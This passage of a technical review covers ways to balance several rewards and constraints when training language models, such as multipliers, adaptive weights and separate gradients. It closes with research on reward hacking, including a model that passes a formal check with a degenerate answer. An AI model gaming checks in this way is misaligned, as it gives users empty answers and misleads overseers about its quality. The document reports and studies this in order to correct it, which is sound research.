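| Equal weights, normalised first | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Tuned weights, summed first | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Tuned weights, normalised first | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
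| Multipliers, summed first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Multipliers, normalised first | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the model learned to make progress but left the road more often than before training. The tuned weights were 0.8 for the drivable area and 0.05 for the softer average, yet compliance still fell to 0.643 when the team summed the scores before normalising. This is expected, because the 0.05 weight cancelled wherever all 16 sampled paths stayed on the road or all left it, so the softer average counted in full. Normalising each score before summing recovered most of the lost compliance, but the model still ended slightly below its starting point.

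Multipliers did much better in either order, which is good evidence that adjusting the penalty matters more here than the order of the arithmetic. The order did affect how well the policy responded to the multipliers. With summed scores, the drivable-area multiplier climbed almost to its maximum while compliance stayed under its target and progress kept rising. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, collisions became more common and the weight shifted from the drivable area to collisions.

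A reward that dropped to zero after any violation also left the overall score below its starting value. The strongest competing method was PPO with multipliers. It had fewer collisions than Constrained GRPO (98.6% of scenes had none) but made less progress (0.721). Its overall score was lower on the first stage (0.737 versus 0.774) and slightly higher on the second (0.536 versus 0.516), which starts the car from a bad position to test whether it recovers. PPO needs a second network, while Constrained GRPO doesn't.

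No method stayed within the drivable area in the required 99% of these scenes. The best one left the road in 7.2% of them, about seven times the permitted rate.

### Arithmetic with a floor under correctness

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reversed the usual roles by making brevity the reward and correctness a constraint. The other constraints were format and giving an integer as the answer. Girgis and colleagues explain that they still see value in correctness above the threshold, and that the constraint is there to stop the policy from giving wrong answers in order to be brief. The target for correctness was 75% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 90% for the 3-billion one and 95% for the 7-billion one.

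| | 1.5B correct | 1.5B tokens | 3B correct | 3B tokens | 7B correct | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multipliers | 0.604 | 347 | 0.642 | 753 | 0.891 | 328 |
| GDPO | 0.629 | 297 | 0.770 | 330 | 0.768 | 127 |
| Multipliers, summed first | 0.640 | 247 | 0.751 | 335 | 0.731 | 120 |
| Multipliers, normalised first | 0.712 | 293 | 0.802 | 350 | 0.887 | 257 |

The largest accuracy gap is at 7 billion parameters, where Constrained GRPO got 88.7% right and GDPO, which also normalises rewards separately but has no multipliers, got 76.8%. GDPO's answers were half as long, though, so the two methods balanced accuracy and brevity differently, and a larger weight on correctness might have narrowed the gap. GDPO's 7-billion model was no more accurate than its 3-billion one, and the extra ability seems to have gone into shorter answers. The smallest model gives the cleanest comparison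 because the two methods' answers were nearly equal in length, and there Constrained GRPO was 8 points more accurate. The table has no scores for the untrained models or for training on correctness alone, so it cannot show how much the brevity reward reduced accuracy.

The models met all their targets on the training problems, but on the test problems the 7-billion-parameter model fell about 6 percentage points short of its 95% target. Even a multiplier that works as intended therefore controls the violation rate only on the training prompts.

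The targets differ by model size because a small model may be unable to meet a high one. If a target is impossible to meet, its multiplier keeps rising, and since the weights add up to one, this takes weight from the reward and from every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other constraints can stall completely, and they suggest tightening the thresholds gradually during training. They have no method for choosing thresholds that are sure to be attainable.

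### Multipliers that never settle

A multiplier reacts to violations after they happen, so it tends to overshoot. The penalty keeps growing while the policy is over the limit, becomes far too heavy, and then takes a long time to come down. With one of the objectives that Moskovitz and colleagues tried, which maximised the rewards while capping each one, the multipliers and the rewards swung widely throughout training. Averages over several runs can hide such swings.

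For a long time, theoretical guarantees covered only an idealised setting, in which the average of all the policies and multipliers produced during training converges to the right answer. But a developer deploys the last policy, which need not converge.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a two-action problem like the one above. One action earns 1 and breaks the rule, the limit is 30%, and a small penalty discourages moving away from a reference policy that already breaks the rule 30% of the time. The correct answer is to stay there, with a multiplier of 1. Starting at that policy with a multiplier of 0, and using their step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the ordinary updates give this sequence:

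| Update | Chance of breaking the rule | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 1.98 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0 |

By update 30 the policy is almost back where it began, and the cycle repeats. The average violation rate over these 30 updates is 0.28, which is close to the limit, but the policy is rarely near the limit at any given update. Stopping training at update 6 gives a model that breaks the rule 82% of the time, and stopping at update 20 gives one that almost never earns the reward. Smaller steps help because, near the solution, the ordinary updates spiral inwards if both step sizes are below about 0.24 and outwards if they are larger.

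The proposed fix is an *optimistic* update, which uses a forecast of the next gradient. In the version that Li, Ju and Shroff tested on language models, the multiplier moves by $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of $g_t$, where $g_t$ is the current excess over the limit. If the excess has fallen from 5 points to 3, the ordinary update uses 3 and the optimistic one uses 1, so the multiplier stops growing before the policy reaches the limit.

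They prove that with exact updates the last policy and multiplier approach the solution at a geometric rate. For a neural network trained on samples, they guarantee only that training reaches a region around the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. A designer would most want a guarantee for a strict constraint, which allows no violations, but the theorem does not cover this case because no policy can have a violation rate below zero.

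The experiment used Alpaca-7B again, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Training with the optimistic multiplier satisfied the safety constraint and kept competitive rewards, while ordinary training ended up less safe. Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately chose settings that would make the ordinary method unstable. Their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, while Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04. The result shows that the optimistic version tolerates such settings, but not that Safe RLHF was unstable with the settings Dai and colleagues used.

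In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) avoid reinforcement learning by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses that people have ranked and needs no reward model. The difficulty is that people rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, not by helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm.

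Du and colleagues get round this in two stages. They first train a policy $\pi_r$ on the helpfulness rankings with ordinary DPO. How much more likely $\pi_r$ makes a response than the starting model does reveals how helpful it is, so $\pi_r$ can stand in for a reward model. They then train the final policy $\pi$ on the harm rankings. For a more harmful response $y_h$ and a safer one $y_s$, the loss, after some cancelling, is

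$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_h \mid x)}{\pi(y_h \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)}{\pi(y_s \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy must stay near the starting model. The loss falls when $\pi$ cuts the probability of the harmful response by a larger factor than that of the safer one, with $\pi_r$ as the point of comparison. The larger $\lambda$ is, the further the two factors must diverge to reach the same loss. The method needs two models where Safe RLHF needs three, and it repeats the second stage over several rounds.

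Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far the policy their method returns can fall short of the best one and exceed the permitted cost. These bounds depend on how well the ranked pairs cover the responses a model might give, unless the method can collect new rankings as it trains. Li, Ju and Shroff class this method among those that lack a guarantee for the last policy. Both can be true, because a guarantee for the policy a method returns need not apply to the last one it trained.

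Another way to avoid the swings is to compute the best multiplier from a formula first and then train the policy once. The multiplier stays fixed during training, so it cannot oscillate. However, the formula assumes that the policy can match the ideal distribution over responses exactly, and Li, Ju and Shroff point out that a neural network may not be able to.

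## The view that the balance shifts during training

A multiplier adjusts a penalty during training only where the designer has stated a limit. Some researchers claim more broadly that no fixed combination of rewards can stay right, even when all of them are soft preferences. How a reward relates to the total depends on the responses the policy currently gives, and every update changes those responses.

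Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward is for a correct answer, the clarity reward is for a step-by-step layout, and the conciseness reward is for a response shorter than the average of all responses sampled so far. For comparison, they also trained the model on the accuracy reward alone.

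| Trained on | Accuracy, steps 20–40 | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| All three rewards | 0.465 | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

The two runs looked similar early on. Later, the model trained on all three rewards lost more than a quarter of its peak accuracy, while its clarity score rose to 0.99. The conciseness reward probably contributes to this because its standard depends on the average answer length. As answers get shorter, the policy has to write still shorter ones to keep earning the reward.

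### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang analyse a small improvement step that moves probability towards responses with a high combined score $s$. If the step must also keep the new policy close to the old policy $p$, the best new policy is

$$p^+(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta s(x,y)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. When $\eta$ is small, each response's probability changes by a factor of about $1 + \eta(s - \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Multiplying each change in probability by the response's reward $r_m$ and adding them up gives the change in the expected reward:

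$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim p}(r_m, s)\bigr] + O(\eta^2)$$

This is the *covariance law*. To first order, a reward improves if the policy's higher-scoring responses also tend to earn more of that reward, and it gets worse if they tend to earn less. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \lambda_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} \lambda_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

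Ichihara and colleagues derived a formula for the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage, and it has the same numerator. Under the covariance law, that numerator predicts which rewards will rise, and the prediction can change as the rewards' variances change. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of 0.25 when the policy earns it half the time and about 0.01 when the policy earns it 99% of the time. As a reward nears its maximum, its variance term shrinks, and its covariances with the other rewards determine whether it keeps its gains.

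Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that gives only two responses. Suppose one is a long correct solution that earns the accuracy reward but not the other two, and the other is a short, clearly laid out wrong answer that earns clarity and conciseness. With equal weights, they score 1/3 and 2/3. If the policy gives the wrong answer with probability $q$, the covariance between accuracy and the score is

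$$q(1-q)\,(1-0)\left(\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,q(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.1$ the covariance is −0.03. With a step size of 1, the law predicts that accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.87, and the exact update gives 0.866. Each update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.4. The policy gives the wrong answer 53% of the time after seven updates and 99% of the time after 20, even though the average combined score rises at every step. With an accuracy weight above one half, accuracy would rise instead.

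Accuracy falls from the start in this example. Adding a third response, a long wrong attempt that earns no reward, reproduces the rise and fall seen on MATH-500. The policy below starts by giving the long wrong attempt 80% of the time, and the weights stay equal throughout.

| Update | Correct solution | Short wrong answer | Average score | Covariance of accuracy with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
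| 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.038 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.32 | +0.003 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.57 | −0.039 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.65 | −0.016 |

The correct solution always scores 1/3, which is well above average while most responses are failures but below average once short wrong answers are common. The same formula that first trained the policy to solve the problem then trains it to stop doing so, even though the rewards and weights have not changed.

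The law has had mixed results on real training runs. It worked on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. The rewards there include a proxy for helpfulness, which is higher for longer answers, and conciseness, which is higher for shorter ones. The helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the score on 42% of training prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19.

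But the law did not predict some larger declines. On MATH-500 the covariance of accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell by 0.14 from its peak. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 despite a positive covariance. Lu and Jiang reply that the law describes only a single step. This doesn't fully explain the declines, because a series of steps that each raise accuracy cannot lower it. The cause must be something the law leaves out. One possible cause is that a neural network can't adjust each response separately, so an update that favours a short answer to one problem also shortens the answers to others. Another is the difference between training and test problems.

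### A floor under the covariance

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, watches the covariance between each reward and the weight that the response receives in the update. This weight is the advantage, adjusted for how far the token probabilities have moved and set to zero where clipping blocks the update. COVER keeps a moving average $\bar c_m$ for each reward and compares it with a floor $c_m^*$:

$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\bigl(\eta_\lambda \max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar c_m)\bigr)$$

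Here $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast the weight changes. If the average covariance is below the floor, the weight rises in proportion to the shortfall. Otherwise it stays the same, so unlike a multiplier, it never decreases. The calculation uses statistics from the ordinary training batch, so it adds almost no computation.

The table shows the effect of different floors on accuracy, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500.

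| Floor for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest floor gave the best result, a gain of 0.077 in final accuracy. But the covariance of accuracy normally lies between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached 0.20, so with a floor of 0.20 or above, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. At those settings it was gradually shifting weight to accuracy on a schedule rather than responding to drops in covariance. With a floor inside the normal range, it did no better than equal weights. The test set has only 100 problems, so the gain is about eight problems, averaged over three runs.

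A designer could also choose a larger fixed weight. Lu and Jiang tested this on IFEval by fixing the weights at the averages that COVER had used. Instruction following was 0.714 with COVER and 0.676 with the fixed weights, which they take as a sign that timing matters. But helpfulness was higher with the fixed weights, at 0.764 compared with 0.729 for COVER.

On MBPP, COVER cut the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but the conciseness score fell from 0.864 to 0.720. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protected one objective by giving up some of another, as it did on MATH-500. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a floor of 0.10 roughly halved the drop in accuracy over the first 210 steps, from 0.357 to 0.187, while a floor of 0.40 increased it to 0.493.

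A low covariance is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the policy is neglecting a reward or has already learned it. On GSM8K, accuracy climbed from 0.08 to 0.90 in 35 steps, and its covariance then shrank to about a sixth of its earlier value. COVER responded by raising the accuracy weight on 77% of steps, with no benefit. In a safety experiment, the harmlessness score was 0.999 before training started, but COVER raised the harmlessness weight on every step until it made up about 70% of the total.

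### Weights that follow progress

An earlier proposal, from a team that included Lu and Jiang, moves the weights towards rewards with more room for improvement. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that under fixed weights, training effort keeps going to rewards that cannot improve further. They also argue on geometric grounds that fixed weights can miss parts of the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes where no reward can improve unless another gets worse. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. If the weights add up to one, the balanced policy always totals 0.4 and one of the other two always totals at least 0.5, so no fixed weights select the balanced policy.

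This argument is weaker for language models than it looks. A policy that acts like the first policy half the time and like the second the rest of the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy on both rewards. Since a language model is a randomised policy, dents of this kind can arise only from limits on what the network can represent or learn.

Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two rules. One uses the *hypervolume*, the volume of the region of scores that the checkpoints saved so far equal or beat. After each update, the method measures the policy on validation problems, computes how much the new checkpoint enlarges the hypervolume, and multiplies the next step's rewards by

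$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the enlargement. The factor is 0.5 when the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. The extra cost is an evaluation after every step.

The factor is the same for every response, however, so it leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged. GRPO then cancels it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B, accuracy differed from the fixed-weight runs by −0.007 to +0.018, which is probably variation between runs. With plain REINFORCE, the factor acts roughly like a larger or smaller step. There the method improved accuracy (by 0.012 to 0.016), length and clarity in two of three weight settings. In the third, with equal weights, accuracy and clarity got slightly worse.

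The other rule does change the balance. At each step it computes a separate gradient for every reward, the direction of parameter change that would raise that reward fastest. It then shifts weight towards rewards whose gradients align with the overall direction. In the main test, on Qwen3-8B, it beat three fixed-weight settings on accuracy, length and clarity. It made almost no difference when Lu and Jiang later ran it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where final accuracy was 0.361 against 0.359 with equal weights. Favouring aligned gradients could take weight away from a neglected reward whose gradient points in a different direction.

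He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, wanted a cheaper rule. They found that in tool calling, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then. Once a reward has levelled off, they argue, its remaining variation is mostly noise. SAW, short for stage-aware dynamic weighting, measures each reward's *coefficient of variation*, its standard deviation divided by its mean over the whole batch, and sets the weights in proportion:

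$$\omega_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

Suppose the policy has nearly mastered correctness and one response shows the first sign of the right format. The coefficient of variation is 0.02 for correctness and 1.73 for format, so format gets 99% of the weight.

| Correctness | Format | GRPO advantage, plain sum | GRPO advantage, with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.73 |
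| 1.00 | 0 | 1.63 | −0.56 |
| 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With SAW, training reinforces the response with the better format. This is the right choice only if the 0.04 is real progress. If a checker gave it by mistake, SAW puts nearly all the weight on an error.

He and colleagues trained models on the same tool-calling data as the Nvidia team and tested them on a newer version of the Berkeley leaderboard, with 3,331 cases.

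| | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Seconds per step, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 119 |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 344 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 122 |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 124 |
| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 357 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 125 |

SAW was ahead in all four comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.04 points, or roughly 3 to 35 cases. On a summarisation task, it raised the total score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same language-model judge supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the test could not show whether a policy had learned to score well with that judge without writing better summaries. The clearest result is that SAW added under 3% to the time per step, while gradient-based weights added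 159% to 189% with just two rewards.

SAW is a poor fit for strict constraints. A pass-or-fail reward that the policy earns with probability $p$ has a coefficient of variation of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls towards zero as $p$ approaches one. SAW therefore gives a rule less weight as violations become rare. If the policy keeps a rule in 99% of its responses and gets half its answers right, the rule gets 9% of the weight and correctness gets 91%. He and colleagues let designers multiply SAW's weights by priorities of their own, but a fixed priority cannot compensate for a weight that keeps shrinking.

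### Reacting after the damage

Adaptive weights respond to measurements of the policy's current behaviour, so they act only after an objective has begun to slip. For example, on XSum, a news summarisation task, Lu and Jiang rewarded coverage of the reference summary, faithfulness to it, and conciseness. The coverage score fell by almost half in the first ten steps and collapsed again near step 100, when the summaries shrank to about four tokens. COVER, an adaptive method, raised the weight on coverage at every step, but that weight's share of the total rose only from 33% to 35% by step 10 and 40% by step 100. Coverage finished at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under fixed weights.

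A faster controller or a higher floor would react sooner, but it would also react to noise and to rewards that have merely levelled off. Correcting the weights late undoes the damage slowly. In the two-response example, the policy gives the wrong answer 99% of the time after 20 updates. Raising the accuracy weight to 0.6 then would take another 23 updates to bring the wrong answer below one half. With real sampling, recovery would take longer, because about five out of every six groups of 16 responses would contain no correct answer to reinforce.

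### Separate gradients

Another approach is to keep the rewards separate and combine their gradients. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a clipped objective and a full gradient for each reward, then combines the gradients by a rule that depends on the angle between them.

When two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the longer one can still dominate their sum. ORPG mixes the sum with a version that replaces each gradient's length with its square root, then rescales the result to the length of the original sum. The adjusted version's share grows as the directions get closer, up to a quarter. With gradients at 60 degrees, a length ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 3.6 to 1, and a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 48 to 1. The rule therefore has little effect unless one gradient is much longer than the other.

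If the gradients point in opposing directions, the rule depends on the designer's priorities. For two equal objectives, ORPG removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. When one objective $p$ has priority over a secondary one $a$, it changes only the secondary gradient:

$$\tilde g_a = g_a - \frac{g_p \cdot g_a}{\lVert g_p \rVert^2}\, g_p$$

If the correctness gradient is (1, 0) and the length gradient is (−0.5, 1), their sum is (0.5, 1), which halves the progress on correctness. The correction changes the length gradient to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1). To first order, the length reward then no longer slows progress on correctness.

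Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on two tasks. In the maths task, the rewards were for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. In the assistant task, they were for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | Maths accuracy | Maths tokens | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 59.3% | 1,392 | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 66.0% | 2,400 | 5.19 | 6.70 |
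| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The untrained model got 65.5% of the maths problems right with 3,165 tokens per answer. ORPG therefore shortened the answers without losing accuracy, whereas GRPO and GDPO lost five to six points. But adding the separate gradients did nearly as well as ORPG. Both methods calculated a correct answer's length advantage by comparing it with the other correct answers in its group, and gave wrong answers no length advantage. This form of gating probably explains most of their lead over GRPO.

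ORPG's rule for combining gradients made a bigger difference in the assistant task, raising helpfulness by 0.40 over simple addition. These scores come from the same reward and cost models that supplied the training signal, so they would not expose reward hacking. Most of the gain came from rebalancing compatible gradients, since gradients opposed each other in only 6.5% of updates on average. Lu and Jiang likewise found little conflict between gradients, even in a model that was losing accuracy. Methods that only repair conflicts may therefore miss most of the problem.

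ORPG needs a backward pass through the network for each reward and enough memory to store the gradients. The 100 steps of maths training took 175 GPU-hours, and the policy update took 474 of the 789 seconds per step. Fang and colleagues have implemented the rule only for two rewards.

### Separate policies

*Rewarded soups* goes further and trains a separate copy of the model on each reward. It then averages the copies' parameters:

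$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$$

With $N$ rewards, this takes $N$ training runs but produces a single model, and changing the balance requires only averaging again, not retraining. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) point out in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* that copies that have drifted far apart can merge into a model that is poor at everything. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, the copy trained on conciseness alone drifted so far that its answers were two tokens long and none were right.

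Ghari and colleagues merge the copies every $m$ steps and restart each one from the merged model. If $m = 1$, each copy takes a single step before the merge, and the average is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\theta - \eta \nabla L_i) = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the loss for reward $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. This is the ordinary update for a weighted sum. If $m$ equals the length of the whole run, the method is rewarded soups. Intermediate values let each copy learn something specific to its reward without drifting too far.

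Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on how far the merged model can be from the best compromise. The bound tightens when the rewards favour similar policies, and frequent merging limits the error from drift. The proof assumes that the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. They report better performance than both extremes in tests on drug-like molecules, DNA sequences and text summaries. The method trains one copy of the model per reward throughout, although updating only a random subset of the copies between merges can reduce the computation.

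Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine the policies' outputs instead of their parameters. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and one shared negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All the policies run on the same network, and a learned prefix tells the network which one to act as. At each token, PRISM combines their *logits*, the scores that the network converts into probabilities:

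$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Here $z_k^+$ comes from the positive policy for reward $k$ and $z^-$ from the negative policy. The designer can change the weights $\alpha_k$ after training. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, giving one positive policy a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 each always produced the best result on that policy's reward.

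PRISM's advantage was largest where the other methods had barely learned one of the rewards. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used the required format 81% of the time after PRISM training, compared with 28% for the best competing method. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 33.0% against 30.8%. The leads on other models were smaller. The paper reports an eight-point lead on Qwen2.5-1.5B across two science benchmarks, but one average in its results is wrong, and the correct lead is 2.6 points. In tool calling, replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered scores by 0.9 to 1.8 points, so separating them helped only modestly.

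The derivation's assumption that each policy's training is independent of the weights holds only for a single improvement step. PRISM samples its training responses from the combined policy, so the weights used during training still affect what each policy learns. With $N$ rewards, PRISM also needs memory and computation for $N+1$ policies during both training and use. With three rewards, generating a response therefore takes about four times as much computation as with a single policy.

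## The view that the rewards themselves are flawed

The fifth explanation is that the rewards themselves are flawed. If a reward gives credit to responses that the designer would reject, or if no reward measures something the designer cares about, training teaches the wrong behaviour even when the rewards are perfectly balanced. Normalisation, gates, multipliers, adaptive weights and separate policies are different ways to combine the scores, and all of them rely on the scores being right. The oldest evidence for this explanation comes from training on a single reward, where an imbalance between rewards cannot be the cause.

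### One learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a measure of true quality that they could easily query thousands of times. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold standard. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. When they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

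They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. In one set of experiments they used reinforcement learning, and in another they sampled $n$ answers and kept the one that scored highest (best-of-$n$). The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

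where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Setting the slopes to zero puts the peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By these formulas, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence is 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance.

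Noise alone does not explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus independent noise of the same variance. When a policy gains one point of learned reward, on average half a point is quality and the other half is noise. Quality rises more slowly than the learned reward, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed quality with normal or tightly bounded noise, so the fall in their curves must have another cause. A plausible one is that the policy produces kinds of responses that were absent from the reward model's training data.

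The gold standard was a model, and no human judged the final answers. Still, the pattern has appeared elsewhere. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation degrades similarly even though it trains no separate reward model, and each round of retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline by less than the last. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the distance the policy moves and the amount of preference data as separate budgets, a distinction the earlier work had not formulated as a law.

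The rise and fall isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Other flawed rewards can cause an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that training can easily produce more of. Moskovitz and colleagues found that when there are two rewards, each one's safe limit shifts in the presence of the other.

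### Constraints that a program can check

A reward can also be accurate and still leave out most of what the user wanted. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that pair a request with a formal constraint, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program checks only the constraint. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that language-model judges scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00.

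Yoon and colleagues trained models on such checks, using GRPO on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model and two sizes of Qwen3, each Qwen3 model with and without a reasoning phase. Averaged over the five settings, the score for satisfying constraints on IFBench, a benchmark of this type, rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

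Some loss of quality is legitimate, because a ten-word answer cannot go into depth. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where it met the constraint only after training. The effect is milder in public models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the one trained with checkable rewards satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so constraint checking may not account for the whole difference.

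Yoon and colleagues' repair starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{const}$$

The checker approximates the first term on the right, but the reward omits the second, which measures how natural the response is as an answer to the request alone. Adding a bonus for this term, estimated with the untrained model, led the policy to write long, repetitive answers, because repeated phrases are highly predictable.

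Their method, CALIF, gives a response a fixed bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls within a certain range and it satisfies at least one constraint. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request without the constraint, set the lower and upper ends of the range. A response below the range gets only the checker's reward, and a response above it gets no reward.

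| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint score | Quality | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five settings, CALIF kept quality at 4.59 and raised the constraint score by 7.7 points, compared with 18.0 for training with the checker alone. Many of the points CALIF missed were probably worth little. On three other benchmarks, which score the content of answers as well as their form, CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training beat them in only 14.

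### Rubrics

For open-ended questions, many developers now write a *rubric*, or list of criteria, for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is their weighted share. The reward is therefore a weighted sum with many components. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analysed a collection with about 26 criteria per prompt.

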